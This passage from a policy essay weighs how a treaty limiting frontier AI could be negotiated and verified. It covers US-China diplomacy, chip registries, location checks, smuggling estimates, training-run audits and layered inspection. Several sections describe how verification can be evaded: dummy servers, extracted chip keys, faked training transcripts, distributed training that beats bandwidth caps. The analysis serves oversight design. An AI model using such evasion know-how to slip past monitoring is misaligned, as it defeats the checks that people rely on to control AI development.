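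Democracies could instead agree first, as in Amodei's plan, and approach authoritarian governments later. They already have alliances and host most of the companies that matter for making chips. But without China, they can't restrain AI development very far before losing their lead. They may also find it hard to stay united. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used the CoCom committee to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of that experience, concludes that crafting effective export controls against China is harder. Incentives can help keep a coalition together. When the Trump administration was replacing Biden's rules on chip exports, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised it to keep a system of country tiers and to treat partners such as India, Israel and Poland more favourably. A coalition could reserve its best tier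 for countries that accept its limits on AI.

A UN process would give every state a say, and smaller countries might find the result more legitimate. It would also give reluctant states many chances to delay. Negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, spent more than two years on a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and in 1996 India blocked the final text. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a large majority adopted it, but a vote there cannot oblige a state to ratify.

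These routes can be combined. The United States and China could agree on the limits on frontier development, their allies could police chip exports, and a UN body could handle membership for other states. A general UN process seems least suited to setting the limits, because most UN members have no frontier developers to restrain.

### Does everyone have to join?

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty, argues that not every state needs to join. A coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and remote access to them could stop outsiders from training frontier models.

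The supply chain for AI chips is narrow. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them in a couple of plants, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the memory the chips need. If China, the United States and their close allies all joined, a state outside the agreement would have to reproduce this whole chain, which even China is struggling to do.

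Monitoring members' data centres would keep outsiders from secretly renting chips there over the internet. Chips that outsiders already owned would wear out or become obsolete. The draft's research ban would also apply to members' citizens abroad, so a researcher who left to continue the work would risk arrest.

The argument is convincing for most small countries, but less convincing about chips already outside the coalition. Suppose a non-member has 10,000 H100s and a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year. After five years, about 5,900 are left. But if better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, as the MIRI drafters estimate, each surviving chip will be 243 times as useful for training, and the non-member's effective capacity will have grown about 140-fold. That capacity would shrink only if methods improved by less than about 11% a year.

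A research ban among members might bring progress close to that, but the team admits that outsiders could continue research and reduce the number of chips they need. It thinks a state with little compute would take many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. To be safe, the coalition would have to bring in or buy out every country with a large stock of chips before it began. The team also considers this vital.

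The supply-chain argument also depends on China being a member. If China stayed out, the coalition could deny it foreign chips but not chips it made itself, and China is the outsider most likely to build the whole supply chain domestically. The argument therefore answers the objection that a small state might refuse to join, but it doesn't solve the bargaining problem between the United States and China.

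MIRI's proposal also leaves less room for error than most treaty proposals. MIRI writes that a single reckless project outside the agreement could cancel out everyone else's caution, and that a pause cannot fully eliminate the risk without global coverage. Ideally, it wants membership at least as wide as that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Almost every country belongs to the NPT, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and all built nuclear weapons, while North Korea left and did the same. The world has so far survived having four nuclear powers outside the treaty, but on MIRI's view it would not survive one successful superintelligence project. The coalition would therefore have to be willing to stop outsiders by force if sanctions failed.

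### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited, and later phased out, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its negotiators worried about free riders, since a country that stayed out could keep making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators and spray cans and sell them to members that were cutting their own production.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. Members had to ban imports of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. They later also banned imports from non-members of some products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid these bans without joining if it showed that it already complied with the treaty's limits.

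The effect of such trade bans grows with the number of members. Suppose a country saves 10 a year by staying out of the treaty but loses 1 a year for each member that stops trading with it. If there are four members, it is better off by 6 staying out. If there are fifteen, it is better off by 5 joining. A country that expects most others to join should therefore join too, even if it doesn't care about the ozone layer.

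Negotiators also offered poorer countries extra time and money to take part. Developing countries with low CFC consumption got ten more years to comply, and in 1990 the members created a fund to help with the cost. They set it at $160 million for the first three years and agreed to add $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol. The trade bans were only part of the reason countries joined, since chemical companies had also found substitutes they could sell at a profit.

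The MIRI team proposes similar rules for outsiders. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or manufacturing equipment, and would ban imports of AI services developed in non-member countries. The export ban should work fairly well because chips are physical goods made in few factories. The import ban would be harder to enforce because customs officers can't tell whether an outsider used a banned model to design a drug or write a program. Montreal's members could find CFCs in a refrigerator, but they faced a similar problem with goods made using CFCs that didn't contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 they decided that banning those goods was not feasible.

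AI differs from CFCs in two larger ways. First, CFCs did damage roughly in proportion to their quantity, so a treaty covering 95% of emissions solved most of the problem, whereas a treaty covering 95% of AI developers might solve very little if a developer outside it built superintelligence. Second, a country may expect AI to make it the dominant power, which no country expected of CFCs. In the example above, a government that valued the chance of winning the AI race at 1,000 would stay out however many members stopped trading with it. Trade measures are therefore more useful for bringing in countries that have no realistic hope of winning, and for keeping those countries from hosting developers who do have one.

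### What would members get?

The MIRI team suggests offering poorer countries technical assistance, help from wealthy members with the cost of monitoring, and access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Middle powers such as South Korea and the Netherlands would need different incentives, because their companies would lose sales of memory chips and chip-making machines. The coalition could buy some of these products for monitored data centres or compensate the companies directly.

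China is unlikely to accept second place in exchange for development aid. The United States could make a freeze less unequal by offering Chinese users its best existing models. It could host the models on American computers, so that China didn't get copies to train further. But China would then depend on a service that Washington could switch off, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Letting China catch up to a common level would be more durable, but the United States would have to give up more.

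Sharing benefits can also undermine the limits. A country that gets chips for medical research can use them to train a general-purpose model if inspectors leave. Giving countries access to supervised computers is safer than giving them hardware, because the coalition can end that access.

### When should a treaty begin to bind?

A treaty usually enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it. This condition can reassure a government that it won't be restraining itself alone. The Montreal Protocol required at least eleven ratifications, from parties that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986. It met the condition in time to take effect on 1 January 1989, less than sixteen months after negotiators adopted it.

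If a treaty takes effect only after every country on a list ratifies it, any one of them can block it. The nuclear test ban treaty requires ratification by 44 named countries with nuclear reactors. Several have refused or delayed, and 30 years later the treaty is still not in force.

An AI agreement would need the United States and China, because neither would accept limits without the other. It could take effect once both have joined and its members together hold a set share of the world's AI chips, for example 90%. No other single country could then block it unless that country held more than a tenth of the chips. Governments could count chips by location or by owner, and the choice matters because American companies own many of the chips in foreign data centres. The treaty should also take effect only if the countries that host TSMC, ASML and the main memory makers join or at least apply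 its export rules, since members could hold most existing chips without controlling the supply of new ones. Negotiators would need a separate arrangement for TSMC, because China does not recognise Taiwan as a state and would object to its signing as one.

### Where diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, no international arrangement limits AI development. The United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other, and have reached a vague understanding about military use.

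Before Xi visited Washington in September, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He said China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Campbell had predicted, roughly correctly, that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that narrower cooperation on the worst risks was possible (*The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, 2026). On 25 September, the White House announced a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which was to meet by November. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

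Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Such an exchange could eventually help a restraint agreement, because governments that use the same tests can more easily agree on a threshold. An incident channel could also help by giving officials practice in reporting failures to a rival. Neither arrangement requires anyone to stop or slow a training run.

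Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. This agreement is wider than the understanding Joe Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons (China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026)). But neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). Even if both governments honour the agreement, it restricts only what armed forces do with AI, and developers can keep making the technology more capable.

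Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails", although they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but EconoTimes points out that the ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He might still accept a bilateral bargain, but he seems unlikely to support a UN treaty.

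Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They will have other urgent business, since their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 and disputes over chips remain unresolved (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Including AI in a wider trade deal would give both sides more to exchange, but a quarrel over tariffs could also end cooperation on AI.

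Other governments have tried to proceed without the United States and China. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Their promises do not limit how fast a company can train its next model. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

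On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The call is not binding, and a framework for managing risks would not necessarily limit AI development. A year is very little time to negotiate a universal treaty, but it might be enough for governments to agree on what inspectors should count and report.

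## Can large stocks of AI chips be found and counted?

Hardware is probably the easiest part of AI development for inspectors to count. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips, which need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. By contrast, a finished model fits on a portable drive, and one researcher can remember a better training method. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk about the MIRI draft treaty, guesses that about three factories make all of the logic dies, the silicon pieces that do an AI chip's calculations. Inspectors could count the dies as they leave those factories. Scher adds that one H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town.

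### From the factory to the data centre

The count would start with factory output. TSMC's production records give a total, but they don't reliably show who ends up with the chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an allegation that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies, which would have appeared in TSMC's records as the customers. To make it harder for a factory to under-report, inspectors could compare its number of dies with shipments of the special memory that every AI chip needs.

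The research group Epoch AI uses sources such as sales and customs records to estimate how many AI chips exist and who owns them. In April 2026 it discovered that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a residual category. Correcting the error cut its estimate by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total. (One H100-equivalent is hardware that matches the performance of one Nvidia H100.) Customs data can show a discrepancy without showing its cause. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this pattern as consistent with smuggling.

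A chip registry would be much more precise. It would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to report every sale, move and disposal. Mistakes like the one about Oracle would mostly disappear, because no chip could appear under two owners. But owners can file false reports, so somebody would have to check that the chips are at their listed locations.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

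A location check limits how far away a chip can be by timing its reply to a message. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from a server in southern Malaysia, could not answer it in less than 26 milliseconds. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer as long as the key is still inside the chip.

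That condition is a weak point because an adversary with physical access might extract the key, as Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They propose identifying each chip by small variations in its hardware instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests. Key extraction is a bigger concern for a treaty than for catching ordinary smugglers, since a government determined to break an agreement would own the chips and have good engineers.

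Estimates of the cost differ. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy think tank IAPS, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from Georgetown University's CSET, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen call the cost feasible but "non-trivial". They think pings work best if a trusted third party runs the system and inspectors follow up suspicious results, and that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. A missed reply could mean that someone has moved the chip, or that the chip is broken or switched off.

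### What inspectors can miss on site

Site visits can reveal discrepancies that import records alone can't, as happened with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of about 50,000 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the chips went to China. US prosecutors are looking into the matter and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

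Inspectors can also mistake dummy equipment for real servers. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* recounts a case involving the server maker Supermicro, in which prosecutors allege that the defendants used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. Inspectors therefore have to switch on some machines, but they don't have to test them all. If a site declares 10,000 servers and 5% are dummies, inspectors who test 60 at random have a 0.95^60, or about 5%, chance of missing every dummy. If only 1% are dummies, they need to test about 300 to be equally confident.

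### Looking for sites that nobody declared

None of these checks would find an undeclared data centre. Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), list several ways to look for one: searching satellite images for buildings and heat, watching for unusual power use, following shipments of hardware and raw materials, monitoring large payments, and rewarding whistleblowers. Most of these need no permission from the country under suspicion. Governments also seem fairly comfortable being watched from a distance. The first nuclear arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied entirely on satellites and other national surveillance, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023).

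Unlike a missile silo, which has only one use, an AI data centre looks much like any other data centre from above. Size therefore makes a big difference to how easily one can be found. If an H100 uses about 1.2 kilowatts, as much as an average American home, 100,000 of them draw 120 megawatts. A site like that needs a large grid connection and cooling plant, and somebody would probably notice its construction. Ten thousand H100s draw 12 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a factory. More efficient chips make sites harder to find. Nvidia's B200 does more than twice the work of an H100 for about 1.4 times the power, so the same computing capacity now needs roughly a third less electricity.

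Scher thinks inspectors could detect big data centres fairly easily, partly because companies like to boast about them, but would find smaller ones "much harder" to detect. Companies might stop boasting once a treaty limited what they could build. Human sources would then matter more, and they work better against large projects because many engineers, builders and suppliers would have to keep the secret.

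### How nuclear inspectors keep their accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience with a similar problem. States report how much uranium and plutonium they hold. At each plant, inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what is still there. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

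The IAEA bases its detection goals on how much material someone would need for a bomb. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity" and aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium in one respect. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so an honest owner should be able to account for every one. Plutonium is sometimes a liquid or a powder and has to be measured. A large reprocessing plant can handle 8,000 kilograms a year, so a 1% measurement error amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

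But a chip removed from a building leaves behind no traces comparable to plutonium's. In 1992, IAEA samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted.

The International Atomic Energy Agency learned from Iraq that good accounts of declared material are little help in detecting undeclared programmes. Inspectors had been visiting Iraq's declared sites for years when the 1991 Gulf War exposed a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information in the countries that accept it. An AI agreement would need to give its inspectors similar powers from the start.

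### How many chips could safely go missing?

An AI agreement would also need its own significant quantity, which could be calculated from the speed of the chips. At 40% use, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days, and 100,000 do so in about 29 days. If training runs of 10^26 FLOP were banned and inspectors could count on finding a secret cluster within a year, a hidden cluster of just under 8,000 H100-equivalents would be tolerable, because it would be found before it could finish such a run.

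How accurate the count must be depends on the size of the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that this stock was roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so 50 million is a reasonable guess for the end of 2026.

| Forbidden training run | Hidden H100-equivalents that would need a year | Share of 50 million |
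|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 0.0002% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 0.02% |
| 10^28 FLOP | 800,000 | 1.6% |

Even a registry that accounted for 99.9% of all chips would miss 50,000, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in two months.

The total number of missing chips matters less than how many of them are used together. If a thousand companies each forgot to report 50 chips, 50,000 would be missing, but each company would need about 158 years to reach 10^26 FLOP with its 50. Inspectors should therefore worry most about large, concentrated gaps like the one at Megaspeed. They can also tolerate more missing chips if they find secret clusters sooner. Finding them within three months instead of a year would raise the middle figure in the table from 8,000 chips to about 32,000.

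Which row matters depends on how much compute a dangerous model would take, which nobody knows. The limit of 10^24 FLOP proposed in MIRI's draft would require an almost perfect count of chips. If the first dangerous model would take 10^28 FLOP, governments could start with a much cruder count.

### The chips that are already missing

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock at the time and a third of China's. That many chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in just over four days if they were in a single cluster, but they are probably spread among many buyers. One vendor described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

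Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips reported missing in indictments and by journalists, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each might sell, which gave 700,000.

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
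|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, started from the 2024 figure from CNAS, another Washington think tank, and Epoch AI borrowed several of CNAS's assumptions about sellers. The evidence is also thin. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of about 100,000 H100s, and called the data patchy and likely unreliable. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up about 90% of the computing capacity in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, so one more case of that size would change the total considerably.

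In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and through intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

Smuggled chips might become easier to find if China joined an agreement. Chinese law doesn't forbid selling them, and the buyers have been hiding them mainly from the United States. An amnesty from American sanctions could persuade many owners to register their chips. But it would also reward people who broke American law, so Congress would probably object.

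### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon take a step towards a registry. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced that it had approved the Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling first introduced in May 2025 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). By 9 December the bill was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, along with two other export control bills, and The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

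The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (June 2026 version) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be an on-site audit, a statement from a trusted owner or a location ping. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. It could waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too much.

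In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), but Foster's account is plausible given what IAPS and CSET found. Nvidia may be more worried that foreign customers will stop trusting chips that report their location, a fear described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

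Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises an earlier version of the Act for making inspections optional and only "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, so visits should be random or at very short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sensible, and nuclear inspectors also use random and short-notice visits.

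For a restraint agreement, the Act's main defect is that it does not apply to chips inside the United States, where 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up, by Epoch AI's estimate. The US government would learn more about chips abroad, but China would learn nothing about chips in the United States. China would also be unlikely to accept a tracking system run by a company that the US Commerce Department had certified. A joint US-Chinese body or an international agency could still use the technology by running the same kind of landmark servers in both countries.

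### China's own chips

About 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI compute, at least by rated speed, though the chips may be slower in practice. Inspectors at TSMC would not see the chips that Chinese factories make, and American export law can't force Huawei to add location checks. An agreement would therefore need inspectors inside Chinese factories, and China would presumably demand the same access to factories that supply American companies.

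Small reporting errors at Chinese chip factories could matter. If the factories made the equivalent of a million H100s in a year and under-reported their output by 5%, the equivalent of 50,000 H100s would go uncounted. The Chinese government would also have far more influence over the factory managers than a foreign inspector would.

On the other hand, China doesn't have many chips to spare. Epoch AI's figures imply a national stock of about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a secret cluster of 100,000 would have taken a twentieth of the country's AI compute away from companies that badly want it. Foreign analysts can also already estimate the size of some Chinese sites. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

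### Old chips, small sites and gaming cards

A registry that began with new chips would miss everything sold before. Because new capacity doubles every nine months, the chips sold by the end of 2025 would make up about 40% of the stock a year later and 16% after two years. But Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, so 20 million old chips would remain as dangerous even as their share of the total fell. They also doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, since each government would assume that the other was hiding some chips.

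Inspectors can partly reconstruct past stocks from records. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed two years later that it had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs. The IAEA checked the country's declared uranium stock against years of operating records and found them consistent. AI chips are also well documented, especially the large share that belongs to a few American cloud companies. But unlike South Africa, a government that had kept a secret reserve of chips would not want inspectors to succeed.

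Small sites are hard to find by any of these methods. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities, use about as much power as sixteen homes. Scher hopes that companies will mostly obey a law requiring them to report such clusters, and that employees will expose some of those that don't. This seems reasonable for ordinary businesses, but less so for a project that a government is protecting. But someone who wanted 8,000 chips in groups of sixteen would need 500 sites, and many more people who might reveal the project. The slow connections between sites would also waste much of the chips' capacity.

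Neither the MIRI draft's monitoring nor the Chip Security Act's requirements cover gaming cards. Each card has a fifth of an H100's speed, so matching 8,000 H100s would take 40,000 cards in theory, and more in practice because gaming cards have less memory and slower connections. For now, governments can probably leave them alone. But if better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year, the number of hidden chips an agreement could tolerate would fall from 8,000 H100s today to about 900 after two years and 100 after four. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers at that point, and think it would be wrong to try.

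## Can inspectors tell what the chips and the researchers are doing?

An inspector can count every chip in a data centre without knowing whether the developer is using them to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. To find out, the inspector may need to examine the developer's code, training data and model weights, which the developer wants to keep from its rivals.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that two states seldom agree to limit weapons, even when both would save money, mainly because monitoring that reveals enough to reassure the other side can also give it information to use in an attack. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors suspected that Saddam Hussein's security services were hiding weapons records, but information about those services could also help an enemy find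 Saddam. In December 1998 American and British forces bombed Iraq, reportedly choosing some targets using information from the inspections.

Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to each of two states. A thorough inspection would catch 90% of violations but expose secrets worth 12, so the inspected state refuses it. A light inspection would expose secrets worth only 2 but would catch only 20% of violations, so the other state considers it useless. They can agree only if someone designs an inspection that catches most violations and exposes secrets worth less than 10.

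Inspections are harder to design for AI than for missiles because AI secrets are easier to use. A rival who learns a better training method can immediately use it to train a better model, while a missile's location helps only someone who plans to attack it.

### Managed access in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with a similar problem. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Under a procedure called managed access, however, the host can cover equipment, switch off computers, lock away unrelated papers and limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms of their choice. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way. Inspectors can also set their chemical analyser to report only substances relevant to the treaty, so they can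 learn whether a nerve agent is present without learning anything about a company's other products.

AI inspectors could likewise ask a narrow question and take away only the answer. But a nerve agent is a specific molecule, while a forbidden training run consists of the same multiplications as a permitted one. The convention also lets the host keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. A chemical plant would struggle to remove every trace in that time, whereas a developer could delete a model in minutes. AI inspections therefore need records that the developer made before the inspectors arrived and can't alter.

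Governments may also be reluctant to use such powers. In the convention's first 25 years, no member demanded a challenge inspection.

### Rerunning part of a training run

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to create these records in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It has four steps:

1. Each AI chip occasionally logs a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint, known as a hash, is a short code that changes completely if a single weight changes, but doesn't reveal the weights.
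2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the code, the data, the settings and regular snapshots of the weights.
3. Inspectors read the logs of a random sample of chips. For each fingerprint, the developer has to produce a matching snapshot and the transcript it belongs to.
4. Inspectors rerun random segments of the transcript. They start from one snapshot and check that they arrive close to the next.

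A secret run on these chips would leave fingerprints that the developer couldn't explain. A developer who declared the run but lied about its data or length could be caught in the fourth step.

Inspectors need much less computation to catch large lies than small ones. Suppose a transcript of a training run has 1,000 segments and 200 are false. Inspectors who rerun 30 segments at random, using 3% of the original computation, will almost certainly find a false one. If only 20 are false, which might still be enough to teach a model something dangerous, they will miss all of them 54% of the time. To reduce that to about 4%, they have to rerun 150 segments, which is very expensive for a frontier model.

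This arithmetic assumes that a false segment always fails the test, but a developer may be able to fake a convincing transcript. In 2023, Choi and colleagues developed a countermeasure that relies on a model temporarily doing slightly better on examples it has just seen. If the model doesn't show this improvement on the declared data, the developer probably trained on something else. The researchers' tests caught every attack published by then, but a government would presumably invent new ones.

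Honest reruns also differ a little, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order. Inspectors therefore need a tolerance tight enough to catch cheating but loose enough to avoid accusing honest developers. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) addresses this problem for models in use by repeating the model's random choices exactly. Given 300 tokens (short pieces of text) from an honest provider and 300 from one that had secretly substituted a compressed model, its test ranked the dishonest sample as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time. That is an excellent result, but a state hiding a training run would be harder to catch than a provider cutting costs.

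### Checking a model without seeing it

Shavit's transcripts contain almost everything a rival would want to steal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a building that could protect them. The inspectors supply and operate the computers inside, so they know nobody has rigged the tests. The developer controls the building, blocks radio signals and searches everyone who leaves. Ideally, the only information that gets out is whether the developer passed.

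The AI chips could also do this work themselves. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could sign a record of the code and data used to produce each model. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets one party test another's encrypted model without either seeing the other's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

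On-chip records would be the most precise evidence available, but Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough to produce them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Under a treaty, the inspected government might also control the company that designed the chips.

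Cryptography could remove the need to trust the chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove mathematically that this model produced a given answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify pacing rules. FlashProve is a prototype with an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). That is far too much for every answer, but if inspectors demanded proof for one answer in 10,000, chosen after the provider had recorded them all, the average overhead would be less than 1%.

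A proof of this kind covers only the work the provider declares, so it doesn't show what the other chips in the building were doing.

### Letting chips run a model but not train one

Inspectors could worry less about what chips are doing if the chips couldn't train a large model. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the weights. A server running a finished model can work almost alone, since it receives a question and sends back text. Limiting the connections between servers would therefore make large training runs very slow while hardly affecting customers.

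Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and fits on a single server. At two bytes per weight, a full update is 200 gigabytes. If each server can send only one gigabit per second, sending one update takes about 27 minutes, and a training run with 100,000 updates takes about five years. A server generating 10,000 tokens a second sends about 0.3 megabits per second, roughly 1/3,000 of the limit.

But researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that groups of chips can train a model while exchanging updates about 500 times less often, with little loss of quality. If this worked for the model in the example, the run would take under four days instead of five years. Inspectors would have to lower the limit to one megabit per second, which would extend the run to ten years but leave little room for customers who want images or video. Compressing the updates would shorten the run again, so the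 limit would need regular revision, just like a cap on FLOP.

A limit on connections also doesn't prevent the use of existing models for AI research. Ten thousand separate servers could each run a model that designs experiments without exceeding the limit.

### Six layers and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues recommend combining several methods, so that a violator who defeats one still has to defeat the others. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself.

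| Layer | What gives a violator away | How ready it is | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the code and data used | Limited versions exist but are probably hackable | Secure designs, outside attempts to break them, adoption by chip makers |
| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Suitable devices, and software that can interpret the traffic |
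| Power meters and other sensors, plus reruns | More computing than the declared work needs | Unsolved technical problems | Better estimates of the power each job needs, and tests for fake records |
| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports it | Could start soon | Unclear how well they work against a determined state |
| Interviews | Employees contradict one another | Could start soon | The same |
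| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages | Already operating | The same, and other countries can't easily check the findings |

If three independent layers of verification each missed 30% of violations, only 2.7% would go undetected by all three. But the layers may well fail together, because a government that controlled its chip makers, data centres and security police could work against all of them at once.

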